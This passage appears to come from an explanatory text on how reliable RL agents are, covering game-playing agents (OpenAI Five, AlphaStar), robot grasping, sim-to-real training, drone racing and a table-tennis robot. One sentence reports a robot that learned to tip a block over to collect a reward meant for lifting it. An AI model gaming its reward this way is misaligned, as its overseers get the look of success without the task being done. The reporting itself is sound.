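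Later that month Five lost both of its games at The International, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars. A third party had chosen the line-ups. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the rules had recently changed. Previously each hero had its own invulnerable courier, and a constant supply of healing items let Five attack without pausing. Five had trained for only six days with the single, vulnerable courier of normal Dota. OpenAI did not think the courier change caused the losses, but the opponents were also much stronger than before, and two games are too few to separate the effects of the two changes.

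OpenAI responded mainly by continuing to train Five, using eight times as much computing power in total. Between October 2018 and February 2019, Five won all ten of its recorded private games against three professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it won 2–0 against OG, the team that had won The International the previous August. The games lasted 38 and 21 minutes.

OG opened with an unorthodox line-up meant to exploit what they saw as Five's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. But they had only two games to test their ideas. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan quoted OG's captain, N0tail, who thought his team would start winning "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. Irpan also pointed out that one ranking placed OG only 11th in the world by then, though he doubted that this mattered much given Five's other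 results.

Five's record against Rerun is separate evidence that it was far from perfect play. When both sides play equally often from each starting position, a perfect player wins at least half its games on average. Five won less than 2% of its games against Rerun, so its exploitability was at least 0.48 out of a maximum of 0.5. This doesn't show whether people could exploit Five, because Rerun was a stronger player in general and had trained for months.

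### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against Five online to find out whether people could beat it reliably. Berner and colleagues report that Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams in this experiment, called OpenAI Five Arena.

| Outcome | Games | Share of all games | Share of games played out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five won outright | 4,075 | 56.2% | 99.0% |
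| The human team abandoned the game | 3,140 | 43.3% | – |
| Five lost | 42 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The 99.4% counts abandoned games as wins for Five. Five would probably have won most of them, since people often left when they were losing, some straight after an unfavourable choice of heroes. A few left for technical or personal reasons. Five's loss rate was 0.6% if it would have won every abandoned game, and 1% if it would have lost them as often as the games that were finished. Both rates are remarkably low for an agent that anyone could play, and the difference between them matters less than how the losses were distributed.

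Only 29 teams won the 42 games that Five lost, and one of them won ten, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reports. ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes these ten wins as a streak. If Five had a 1% chance of losing any game, the chance of it losing a given ten in a row would have been one in 10^20. Skill alone doesn't easily explain the streak either. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the teams with at least one victory won 24% of their games between them, and a team with a 24% chance in each game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts. A team must win about 93% of its games to have even a 50% chance of such a streak, so this team had evidently found a way of playing that usually beat Five.

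According to ONE Esports, the team avoided group fights, at which Five excelled, and attacked along different lanes at once (split-pushing). Players intercepted Five's creeps before they reached the team's base, because buildings are harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near. They used invisibility, which Five handled badly, to damage buildings and escape. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once Five's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before Five's heroes returned to defend it.

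These tactics are all legal and sensible, but they lead to a kind of game that Five's versions may rarely have played against each other. In Vice's *‘We Will Win:’ OpenAI’s ‘Dota 2’ Team Is Crushing Humans Online*, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, similarly advised opponents to use every weakness, build up resources slowly and "never engage Five in a fair fight". He attributed some of the weaknesses to the hand-written rules, which more training would not change, but thought Five could have learned to deal with invisibility.

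Unlike OG, players in the Arena could also share what they discovered on Reddit and the chat service Discord, while Five's weights stayed fixed throughout. "They are not learning, but we humans are," wrote the Swedish player Wagamama. The Thai professional team Alpha Red was the first to beat Five, winning game 459 in 45 minutes, about six hours after the Arena opened.

Brockman concluded that nobody had found an easy exploit like those that work against hand-written game bots, and the results support him. The 115 players who beat Five were mostly from the game's top rank, so the known methods still took a lot of skill. We don't know whether a weaker team could eventually have learned them, because the Arena lasted only four days and OpenAI had already decided to retire Five from competition.

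### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and commands an army of up to a couple of hundred units. Players choose one of three races, each with different units, and must scout to see what the opponent is building. Some strategies beat each other in a cycle. For example, a very early attack can defeat a player who invests in the economy but tends to fail against one who builds defences, and a player who builds defences may fall behind one who invests in the economy.

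Plain self-play can go around such circles indefinitely. To address this, DeepMind used *league training* for its agent, AlphaStar, as Oriol Vinyals and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They first trained a network on nearly a million recorded games to imitate human players, which already made it better than most of them. Copies of this network then entered a league, where they continued to learn by RL in different roles.

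The *main agents*, one for each race, were meant to be strong against every opponent. They played partly against themselves and partly against saved copies of all the league's members, with more games against the copies that were hard to beat. Each copy received a weight of (1 − x)², where x was the main agent's probability of beating it. Three copies beaten 90%, 50% and 10% of the time would get weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so nearly all the games against these three would be against the last two.

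*Main exploiters* were trained only to beat the current main agents. Because they only had to reveal a weakness, they could rely on a crude early attack that any prepared opponent would stop. *League exploiters* looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole. The exploiters periodically restarted from the imitation network, which encouraged them to look for new weaknesses instead of refining old strategies. The main agents then had to learn to beat the saved exploiters too.

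Five had no equivalent, since its old versions had all been trained to play well. Berner and colleagues also note that AlphaStar learned its build orders using statistics from human games, while Five followed a script for buying items, and that AlphaStar's value network received information about the opponent's hidden units during training. This information made the network's estimates more accurate but gave the agent no unfair advantage in real games, because only the policy chooses the actions.

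In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in private matches the month before. The players faced a different agent from the league in each game, so they couldn't use what they learned about one agent in the next game. The agents could also observe all visible parts of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera.

MaNa then played one live game against a new version that had to use the camera, and he won. During the game, he found a mistake that AlphaStar kept making and exploited it. Whenever he flew a transport carrying a few powerful units to the edge of its base, AlphaStar brought its large army home. He then withdrew, and repeating this gave him time to build an army that could win. This version had trained with the camera for only about a week, so we can't tell from this game whether the camera, the short training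 or a lasting weakness was responsible.

Vinyals and colleagues describe a later version of AlphaStar that used a camera view and a limit on its rate of actions. It played anonymously on the game's official European server, where it reached Grandmaster level, the highest rank, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. This is strong evidence of good average play under fairer conditions than before. Anonymity made the ratings more trustworthy because opponents played their normal game, but it also gave them little chance to study AlphaStar and prepare against it, as the Arena players had done against Five. The main test against prepared opponents came from the exploiters inside the league, which could miss weaknesses just as the trained attackers in poker did.

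The clearest later advance came in motor racing. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), by Peter Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI, describes GT Sophy, an agent that drives in a realistic racing simulator and must follow its collision rules. In July 2021, four of these agents lost a team event to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70. The developers then enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and improved the mix of opponents it practised against. Sophy won the rematch in October 104–52.

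## How reliably do robots learn to grasp objects?

Reliability is harder to learn and to measure on a real robot arm than in a video game. Developers can run thousands of copies of a game at once, and the game keeps score automatically. A robot arm practises in real time, its parts wear out, and its developers have to build a way to tell whether it succeeded.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes how seven robot arms at Google learned to pick household objects out of a bin. The method is old but still a useful case, because the researchers tested it hundreds of times on unfamiliar objects and examined the failures.

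At each step, the program receives the gripper's height, whether the gripper is open, and a colour image from a camera above the arm's shoulder. It outputs a small movement in three dimensions, a rotation about the vertical axis, and commands to open or close the gripper or end the attempt. An attempt lasts at most 20 steps. The reward is 1 if the gripper ends up holding an object above a certain height, and 0 otherwise. A penalty of 0.05 for each step before the last encourages quick grasps.

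To label the attempts without human help, the system photographs the bin, drops anything in the gripper back into the bin and takes a second photograph. If the two photographs differ enough, the gripper was holding something.

Such a simple reward avoids some of the problems with more detailed ones. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes another team that wanted a robot to lift a red block and rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face. The robot learned to tip the block over instead.

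### How QT-Opt chooses a movement

QT-Opt learns a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A program with an accurate Q-function needs no separate policy network, because it can simply choose the action with the highest Q. To train the function, the program takes a recorded step, in which action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′, and shifts Q(s, a) towards the target

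r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

When the attempt ends, the target is just r. Kalashnikov and colleagues set γ to 0.9. If the arm holds an object firmly and can end the attempt with a reward of 1, the step before is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85, and the one before that is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.

The same rule can teach a robot to let go of an object. Suppose the gripper is holding a bottle by the cap, and finishing now would succeed half the time, which gives a value of 0.5. Opening the gripper and closing it lower down takes two more steps but raises the chance of success to 95%. Letting go has a value of −0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.67, so the program lets go and tries again.

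In Go, a program can list every legal move, but a gripper can move in infinitely many ways. QT-Opt therefore searches for a good action with the *cross-entropy method*. It draws 64 random candidates, scores each with the Q-function and keeps the best six. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to those six and draws 64 new candidates from it, most of which lie near the good ones. The program runs this search both to choose how the arm moves and to find the maximum in the training target.

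Taking a maximum also tends to pick actions whose value the network overestimates. To reduce this error, QT-Opt keeps two older copies of the network, uses one to choose the action, and takes the lower of the two copies' scores for that action. On the real robots, the success rate was 81% with this method, compared with 63% with a simpler correction.

### 580,000 practice grasps

Q-learning can use old data as well as new, unlike OpenAI Five, which needed data from games its current network had just played. The Q-learning target depends only on what happened after the action and on the latest Q estimates, so it doesn't matter which policy chose the action. This let the team pool grasps from many experiments. Over four months, the seven arms worked for about 800 robot hours and made 580,000 grasp attempts on about 1,000 objects.

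Random movements would almost never have lifted anything, so the team began by collecting data with a scripted routine that lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it again. This routine succeeded 15–30% of the time. The team switched to the learned policy for data collection once its success rate reached 50%.

A policy trained only on the stored grasps succeeded 87% of the time on new objects. The team then trained it further while the robots made another 28,000 attempts with the current policy, and success rose to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues think these attempts helped so much because they exposed the network's mistakes. If the network scores a movement too highly, the robot tries it, and the failed attempt is added to the training data. All the training data for these policies came from real robots, whereas OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand learned in simulation.

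The robots learned to regrasp objects without being programmed to. They also learned to knock over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up, and to separate blocks packed too tightly to grip. When researchers pushed a tennis ball out of the gripper, the arm followed it and succeeded in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for Google's earlier method. With the packed blocks, it succeeded in 19 of 24 attempts. These recoveries are impressive, but success rates of 74% and 79% are well below 96%, which shows how much the success rate depends on the situation.

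### What the 96% measured

In the main test, each of the seven robots made 102 attempts to grasp objects that were not in the training data, and dropped whatever it picked up back into the bin. Of these 714 attempts, 28 counted as failures. Three of those were successes that the photographs had missed, so the true failure rate was about 3.5%.

Because the objects went back into the bin, a robot could pick the easy ones repeatedly. The researchers saw no robot keep picking the same object, but they ran a second test to rule this out. They gave one robot 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects, without replacement, and repeated this five times. They also ran both tests on the earlier method.

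| Test on new objects | QT-Opt | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Objects returned to the bin | 96% | 78% |
| Emptying the bin, first 10 attempts | 88% | 76% |
| Emptying the bin, first 20 attempts | 88% | 72% |
| Emptying the bin, all 30 attempts | 76% | 72% |

QT-Opt emptied the bin in two of the five rounds. If every round used all 30 attempts, only about half of the last ten attempts succeeded, because the remaining objects were mostly small and hard to grasp.

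*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the earlier method, which trained a network on about 800,000 grasp attempts. The training was supervised, meaning that the network learned to predict known answers, in this case whether each attempt had succeeded. Given an image and a proposed movement, the network estimated the chance that making the movement and then closing the gripper would pick something up. Hand-written rules determined when to close the gripper and when to raise it. The robot could correct its aim as it moved, but it did not plan ahead, so nothing in the method favored pushing an object into a better position first.

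*Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Irpan and Pastor, 2018) reports that QT-Opt cut the error rate by more than a factor of five. This is true of the first test, where failures fell from 22% to 4%. Over all 30 attempts at emptying the bin, failures fell only from 28% to 24%. With five rounds, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Comparing figures from separate papers is even riskier. Levine and colleagues measured a failure rate of 17.5% over 30 attempts in their own bin-emptying test, compared with QT-Opt's 24%, but the objects were different and the bins may also have affected the results. Levine and colleagues collected their training data with sloped bins that kept objects from getting wedged in the corners. Many of QT-Opt's bin-emptying failures involved a small black lock stuck in a corner.

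### Unseen objects and any object

Success on unseen objects is good evidence that the policy learned more than a list of familiar shapes. QT-Opt also coped with 28 objects in a bin after training with no more than ten at a time. However, a claim that the robot can grasp *any* object would have to hold for the one it grasps least reliably. By the formula from the first section, a robot with a mean success rate of 96% could still fail every time on a kind of object that makes up 4% or less of the attempts.

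Many of the failures recorded in the main test involved one object, a soft toy octopus. The robot would lift it by a tentacle, judge that it had succeeded and end the attempt, and then the octopus would slip out as the arm rose further. The same policy might fail much more than 4% of the time in a warehouse that mostly shipped soft toys.

Only the objects were really new in the test; the robots, the cameras and the kind of bin were the same as in training. Levine and colleagues warned that their method was unlikely to work well on shelves or in narrow cubbies, because all its training grasps were on flat surfaces. The same caution applies to QT-Opt, which was trained only in bins.

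### Learning from human corrections

More recent work has cut the practice needed for a single task from months to hours by involving people. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system developed at the University of California, Berkeley. An operator first steers the arm through the task 20 to 30 times. The team also trains a classifier, a network that detects from camera images whether the task is complete, and uses its output as the reward.

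The robot then practises while the operator watches, holding a device like a three-dimensional computer mouse. If the arm gets stuck or is about to make a mistake, the operator briefly takes over. The learning algorithm, which is related to QT-Opt's, draws half of each training batch from stored demonstrations and corrections and the other half from the practice session. Operators intervene often at first and hardly at all by the end.

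Luo and colleagues tested the system on 12 tasks, such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, fitting a car dashboard with two arms, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours to learn, though fitting a timing belt took six. Each policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. The full sequence for assembling an IKEA shelf succeeded in all ten trials. Policies that only imitated people, using at least a comparable amount of human data, had an average success rate of about 50%.

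The team tried training without human demonstrations or corrections on three tasks, and the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 100% at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at fitting the dashboard.

These policies succeed more reliably than QT-Opt, but under much narrower conditions. Each policy does one job with known parts. The memory card is already in the gripper when the trial begins, and the arm starts from a random position within a set area. Even under those conditions, 100 successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 2% or 3%.

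Luo and colleagues also explain why the policies are so consistent. During training, the arm's movements gradually form a funnel from the starting area to the slot, and the policy learns to recover from small errors inside it. This suggests that the policy would be less dependable outside the funnel, where it has had little training. When the team moved the motherboard or forced a gripper open, the arms recovered. But the team reports only selected examples of this, without a success rate, so we don't know how often recovery fails.

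### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

Other teams have since compared their own methods with HIL-SERL, and its success rate has varied widely in these tests. In *Res-HIL* (2026), it scored 100%, 94% and 84% on three insertion tasks and 0% on two tasks with cables. The 84% is partly due to a strict definition of success, which required the part to go in edge first. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports 10% on an assembly task after 140 minutes of training, against 62.5% for the paper's new method. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HIL-SERL and a new method both reached 100% on six tasks, and the paper compares how long each took.

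Each of these comparisons came from a team promoting a rival method, which may have put less effort into getting good results from HIL-SERL. The comparisons also used different operators, tasks and time limits. Still, HIL-SERL's scores ranged from 0% to 100%, so a buyer would need to test it on the intended job to judge how reliable it would be there.

Corrections also depend on what a person can demonstrate. *HiFun* (2026) finds that operators directly steering a robot arm and multi-fingered hand could not consistently give reliable corrections on tasks with a lot of contact.

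### Robots in homes, factories and warehouses

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, wants one model to handle many tasks. Its *vision-language-action models* take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a version trained with RL on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts. During training, the model learns from labels showing which actions had a high advantage, and in use it produces actions of that kind.

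The company measured success and throughput, the number of tasks completed in a given time. Adding the robots' own experience more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. The conference version (Amin et al., 2026) limits this claim to some of the hardest tasks. Halving the failure rate is progress, but it could mean going from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%, and a user needs the final rate to judge whether the robot is reliable enough.

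Physical Intelligence also says that the robot made espresso for an entire day, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for real packaging, which it describes as a practically useful level of robustness. Long runs are better evidence than short demonstrations because they include more of the variety of ordinary work. However, all these figures come from the developer, and one day without a breakdown doesn't show how reliable the robot would be over longer periods.

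There is less public evidence from warehouses. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner company that uses its models to pack customers' orders and says success rates and speed have improved with each generation. The accompanying charts cover success rates of roughly 85% to 100% and throughput of roughly 125 to 175 items an hour. Their labels refer to supervised fine-tuning, so the charts appear to show models trained by imitation rather than RL. The partner also mentions less fatigue for its "remote intervention team", the people who step in when a robot gets stuck. The reliability of such a service therefore depends partly on these people, and customers may see far fewer failures than the robots produce.

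### Forty failures an hour

Suppose a warehouse's robots attempt 1,000 picks an hour and succeed at 96% of them, leaving 40 failures. If the box only slips back into the bin, the robot can try again. How much retrying helps depends on why the first attempt failed.

In the table below, the first case assumes that every attempt on every item has the same 4% chance of failing. In the second, 2% of items are impossible for the robot to grasp, and the remaining failures are random.

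| Attempts allowed per item | Items left over per hour, all failures random | Items left over per hour, 2% of items impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 20.4 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 20.0 |

If failures are random, allowing three attempts per item leaves about one item ungrasped every 16 hours and adds about 42 attempts an hour. If the same items fail every time, a person has to deal with one every three minutes, however often the robot tries. QT-Opt's trouble with the octopus and the lock suggests that real failures are often of this second kind. Still, having a person handle 20 items an hour may be acceptable if the robots save enough work elsewhere.

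Retrying works only if the failed attempt did no lasting harm and the robot noticed the failure. A robot that drops a glass vial of medicine can pick up another, but the first is still broken, and each new attempt could break something else. If one failed pick in 1,000 breaks a vial, the warehouse loses one every 25 hours.

An injury is worse than a failed pick, and a robot's success rate hardly constrains how often injuries happen. If one failure in a million crushes somebody's hand, a site that runs 4,000 hours a year and has 160,000 failures in that time would have one such injury about every six years. A company with 100 such sites would have 16 a year. The robots' success rate would still be 96%, and a test with 714 attempts would almost certainly have included no such injury. Injuries can also happen during successful picks. An arm can lift the right box and hit a worker on the way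 to the conveyor, and a test that only checks whether the box left the bin would count this as a success.

### Force, damage and people nearby

These trials mostly measured success rates and speed. QT-Opt's test would have counted a grasp as a success even if the gripper cracked the object while lifting it. HIL-SERL's tasks demand more care, because a memory card pushed too hard can tilt in the gripper and fail to go in. Luo and colleagues also show that the computer started up after the robot had worked on its motherboard. This is a sensible check for damage, but it doesn't measure how often damage occurs, and it can't detect a weakened connector that fails a month later.

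Force limits in these systems came mainly from conventional engineering. In most of HIL-SERL's contact tasks, the learned policy only outputs where the arm should go, and a separate controller limits the force it can use to get there. The whip and pan tasks need fast movements, so the policy commands forces directly. The success rates therefore describe the policy and its controller together and may not carry over to a robot with a different controller.

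The people in HIL-SERL's trials were either operators or experimenters who were disturbing the robot on purpose, and they knew what it was about to do. A warehouse worker who reaches into a bin to free a jammed item may not know, and a success rate for inserting memory cards does not measure how the arm would respond to that worker.

Safety measures can also lower the success rate. Google's team set hard limits on where the gripper could go to keep the arms from colliding with their surroundings. These limits often prevented the gripper from reaching small round objects that had rolled into the corners of the bin. Without them, the robots might have scored above 96%.

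## What carries over when a robot is trained in simulation?

Google's seven robot arms practised for about 800 robot hours to learn grasping. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a hand at OpenAI that practised for roughly 13,000 years, more than 100,000 times as long. It did so in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and the objects around it would move, which ran on 920 computers at once. Simulated practice also avoids the wear and the scoring problems of real arms, and it can't hurt anybody.

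The trained policy then has to control a real robot, which the simulator only approximates. The difference between the simulation and the real robot is often called the *sim-to-real gap*.

### How hardware differs from a simulator

Friction is hard to model because it depends on the exact surfaces in contact. A Rubik's Cube has 26 visible pieces that rub against each other, and some cubes turn much more easily than others when their faces are slightly out of line. Motors and joints are also hard to model. When OpenAI's team sent the same commands to the real robot hand and its simulated copy, the fingers moved visibly differently, partly because a real finger bends at its middle joint before its tip.

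Sensors and motors add delay and noise. If a camera system takes 10 milliseconds to locate a table tennis ball travelling at 20 metres per second, the ball has moved 20 centimetres by the time the robot receives the measurement. The angle sensors that OpenAI's team built into a cube were off by about 6° on average.

Real machines also change with use. The tendons, the cables that move the hand's fingers, kept wearing out. Design changes made them last about five to ten times as long, but even a well-built hand gradually comes to differ slightly from the hand its developers measured.

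### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* means varying a simulator's physics and images during training so that the policy also works on a real robot. Developers choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, and draw new values for every practice episode. If λ stands for all these values and P for the distribution they come from, the policy learns to maximise

J(π) = E over λ from P of E[return of π in the simulator with values λ]

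The developers hope the real robot behaves like one of the simulators in this range, or closely enough for the policy to work.

Randomisation made a large difference to the network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. When the network was trained on simulated images without random variation, its orientation error was 4° in simulation and 129° on the real cube, which is about as bad as guessing. When the team randomly varied the lighting, colours, textures and camera angles, the error rose to 6.5° in simulation but fell to 7.8° on the real cube.

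The control policy has a memory, an LSTM like the one in OpenAI Five. The policy can't observe friction directly, but its memory lets it adjust based on how the cube responds to the first few pushes. Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it does so.

Choosing the ranges by hand took months of trial and error in an earlier project, so the team automated it. *Automatic domain randomisation* (ADR) starts with a single simulator whose values match measurements of the real robot. It then repeatedly picks one quantity, such as friction, sets it to the edge of its current range and draws all the others at random. If the policy's average score at that edge is above an upper threshold, ADR widens the range a little, so the task gets harder as the policy improves. If the average is below a lower threshold, ADR narrows the range.

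The team compared policies on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successes over 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand.

| Training | Simulated hand | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
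| ADR, early in training | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, same training time as the hand-chosen ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies in the first and third rows did about equally well in simulation, but the one trained with ADR did five times as well on the real hand. A good score in simulation is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of a good score on hardware. The longest run also used more computing power, so its lead over the others is not due to wider ranges alone.

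In the earlier project, a policy trained with the manually chosen ranges averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. After the team modified the hand and the simulation, the same policy averaged only 4.0.

### The Rubik's Cube results

Standard software worked out the moves needed to solve the cube, and the learned policy only had to make the hand carry them out. The policy received 5 points for each completed move and lost 20 for dropping the cube. In most experiments, the cube's built-in sensors measured how far each face had turned, because the fingers made this hard to see.

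OpenAI reported a success rate of 60% for scrambles that take 15 face rotations to undo and 20% for the hardest scrambles, which take 26. Each rotation has to be very reliable for a long sequence to be likely to succeed. A hand that completed each rotation 95% of the time would complete 15 in a row 46% of the time and 26 in a row 26% of the time.

These rates are impressive for such a difficult task but far too low for most practical uses. They also show that wide randomisation does not ensure reliability. ADR widens a range when the policy's average score at the edge of that range is good enough, so the policy can still fail badly in particular simulators within the range. Some combinations of values hardly ever occur in training. If ten quantities vary independently and evenly, all ten fall in the highest tenth of their ranges once in ten billion episodes on average. No range covers an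 effect that the simulator leaves out. The team tried to allow for such effects by adding disturbances generated by random networks, but nobody can check that these resemble the missing effects.

### Correcting the simulator with measurements

Another way to narrow the gap is to measure how the real robot differs from the simulated one and build the difference into the simulator. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its joint motors were too complicated to model well with equations, so the team recorded how they responded to commands and trained a neural network to predict the response. They then trained walking policies in a simulator that included this network. With these policies, the real robot ran faster than it had with earlier controllers and could get up after a fall. Later policies from the same laboratory, also trained in simulation, enabled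 the robot to cross mud, snow and streams that the simulator had not included, so learned skills can sometimes carry over well beyond the training conditions.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used a related method for Swift, a racing drone developed at the University of Zurich. Swift flies through a series of square gates at over 100 kilometres per hour. It carries a camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. One network finds the corners of the gates in the camera images, and the drone combines these with the inertial data and a map of the track to estimate its position. A second network, the policy, turns that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. Training rewarded the policy for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view.

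The team first trained a policy in an ordinary simulator, then flew it on the real track while an external motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. The recordings let them make two comparisons.

- They compared the drone's own estimate of its position with the true one. The errors were partly random, so the team fitted a statistical model that generates a range of plausible errors.
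- They compared the drone's actual motion with the simulator's prediction. These errors were much the same each time, so the simulator could look up similar moments in the flight data and apply the corrections recorded there.

They added both corrections to the simulator and continued training in it. In the races, Swift flew without the motion-capture system.

This method needs far less variety in training than wide randomisation because it targets one drone on one track. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the errors it corrects depend on the surroundings, the track, the drone and its sensors, so a new track may need new measurements.

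### Swift against three champions

The track was 75 metres long with seven gates, and each race lasted three laps. The human pilots practised on it for a week and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift's.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP world cup | 7 | 4 |
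| Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. It had the advantage of responding to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

Swift lost ten of its 25 races, but it was slower than the human pilot in only two of them. It lost four by hitting the opponent's drone and four by hitting a gate, so it lost almost a third of all its races through collisions. Twenty-five races are too few to estimate its winning rate precisely.

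The training objective helps explain this. Swift could not detect its opponent, and it always flew for the fastest expected time. Human pilots slowed down when they had a clear lead, which reduced their risk of crashing. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift may have risked too much when ahead and too little when behind. Swift had also never trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often carried on if their drone could still fly.

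### The Abu Dhabi race

Swift's developers chose the drone, built in its sensors and could take measurements on the track. The A2RL Drone Championship, held in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, gave teams less control. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* reports that the organisers designed the drone, which had only one forward-looking camera. They also designed and managed the track. MAVLab, a drone laboratory at Delft University of Technology, won the contest between AI teams, and its drone then beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. It reached 95.8 kilometres per hour, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*.

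This is good evidence that AI racing no longer depends on a laboratory's own track. But teams received track maps and training data in advance, according to MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by a Prague robotics group that also competed. A team can also win a knockout tournament with a handful of good flights, so winning one doesn't show how often the drone would crash over hundreds of laps.

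### Ace's cameras and training

Table tennis adds an opponent whose every shot changes what the robot has to do. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a Sony AI robot arm that slides along two rails and has six rotating joints.

Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimetres. Spin matters almost as much as position, because it bends the ball's flight and changes how it bounces. Ace measures spin by tracking the logo printed on the ball. Three sets of moving mirrors follow the ball and direct its image to event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. The average error in measured spin is about four turns per second, while the spin in top-level play can reach about 160 turns per second.

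During a rally, the policy receives the recent measurements of the ball and the state of the robot every 32 milliseconds. It outputs a target position and speed for each joint. Conventional software turns these into a smooth movement and blocks any movement that would make the arm hit the table or itself. The serves come from a library of movements instead of the RL policy. The team found these movements with a separate search method and tested them on the robot.

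The policy trained entirely in simulation, one shot at a time. Its reward was for returning the ball with certain qualities, such as high speed or a lot of topspin, not for winning the point. Training it to win points would have required a simulated opponent who responds like a person, which nobody knew how to build. The policy therefore did not learn tactics by playing out rallies.

The simulator added noise, delays and gaps to the ball measurements, and randomly nudged the ball after each bounce. The team also used data from real games to correct its model of how the ball leaves the racket. In a later experiment, they replayed recorded match shots to differently trained policies and simulated the robot's response. Policies trained with a realistic amount of sensor noise returned more balls than those trained with none, or with two or four times as much. Extra randomness can therefore reduce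 performance when the developers know the real conditions well, because the policy learns to handle errors that never occur.

Ace also coped with some events that are hard to simulate. In one rally, the ball clipped the net and changed course. The robot began adjusting its swing within 49 milliseconds and returned the ball. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how often the robot succeeds in such cases.

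### Ace's matches in April 2025

Ace played under International Table Tennis Federation rules, on a full-sized court with licensed umpires, with two notable exceptions. The first player to reach 11 points won the game, even with a one-point lead, and Ace tossed and struck the ball with the same arm when serving, which the rules allow only for players with certain disabilities. All its opponents were playing against it for the first time.

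| Opponents | Matches won by Ace | Games won by Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Five elite players, with at least ten years' experience | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Two professionals from Japan's league | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 |

Ace won points mainly by returning the ball consistently. Its winning shots were no faster or more heavily spun than its other successful returns, whereas people won points against it with harder shots than usual, mostly fast topspin. Ace returned balls reliably up to about 14 metres per second, but its return rate dropped sharply above 16, as the human players' did. It returned more than 75% of shots with a spin of up to about 70 turns per second.

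An elite player who beat Ace found that it had trouble with deliveries that carried no spin, according to Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read*. This is one player's impression, but a robot that handles heavy spin well could plausibly still have trouble with a ball that has none.

### Later matches against professionals

Ace has improved since then. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that in December 2025 it played four new opponents, two of them professionals, and lost only to one of the professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers nine sessions against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of them, including Miu Hirano, a former world number five.

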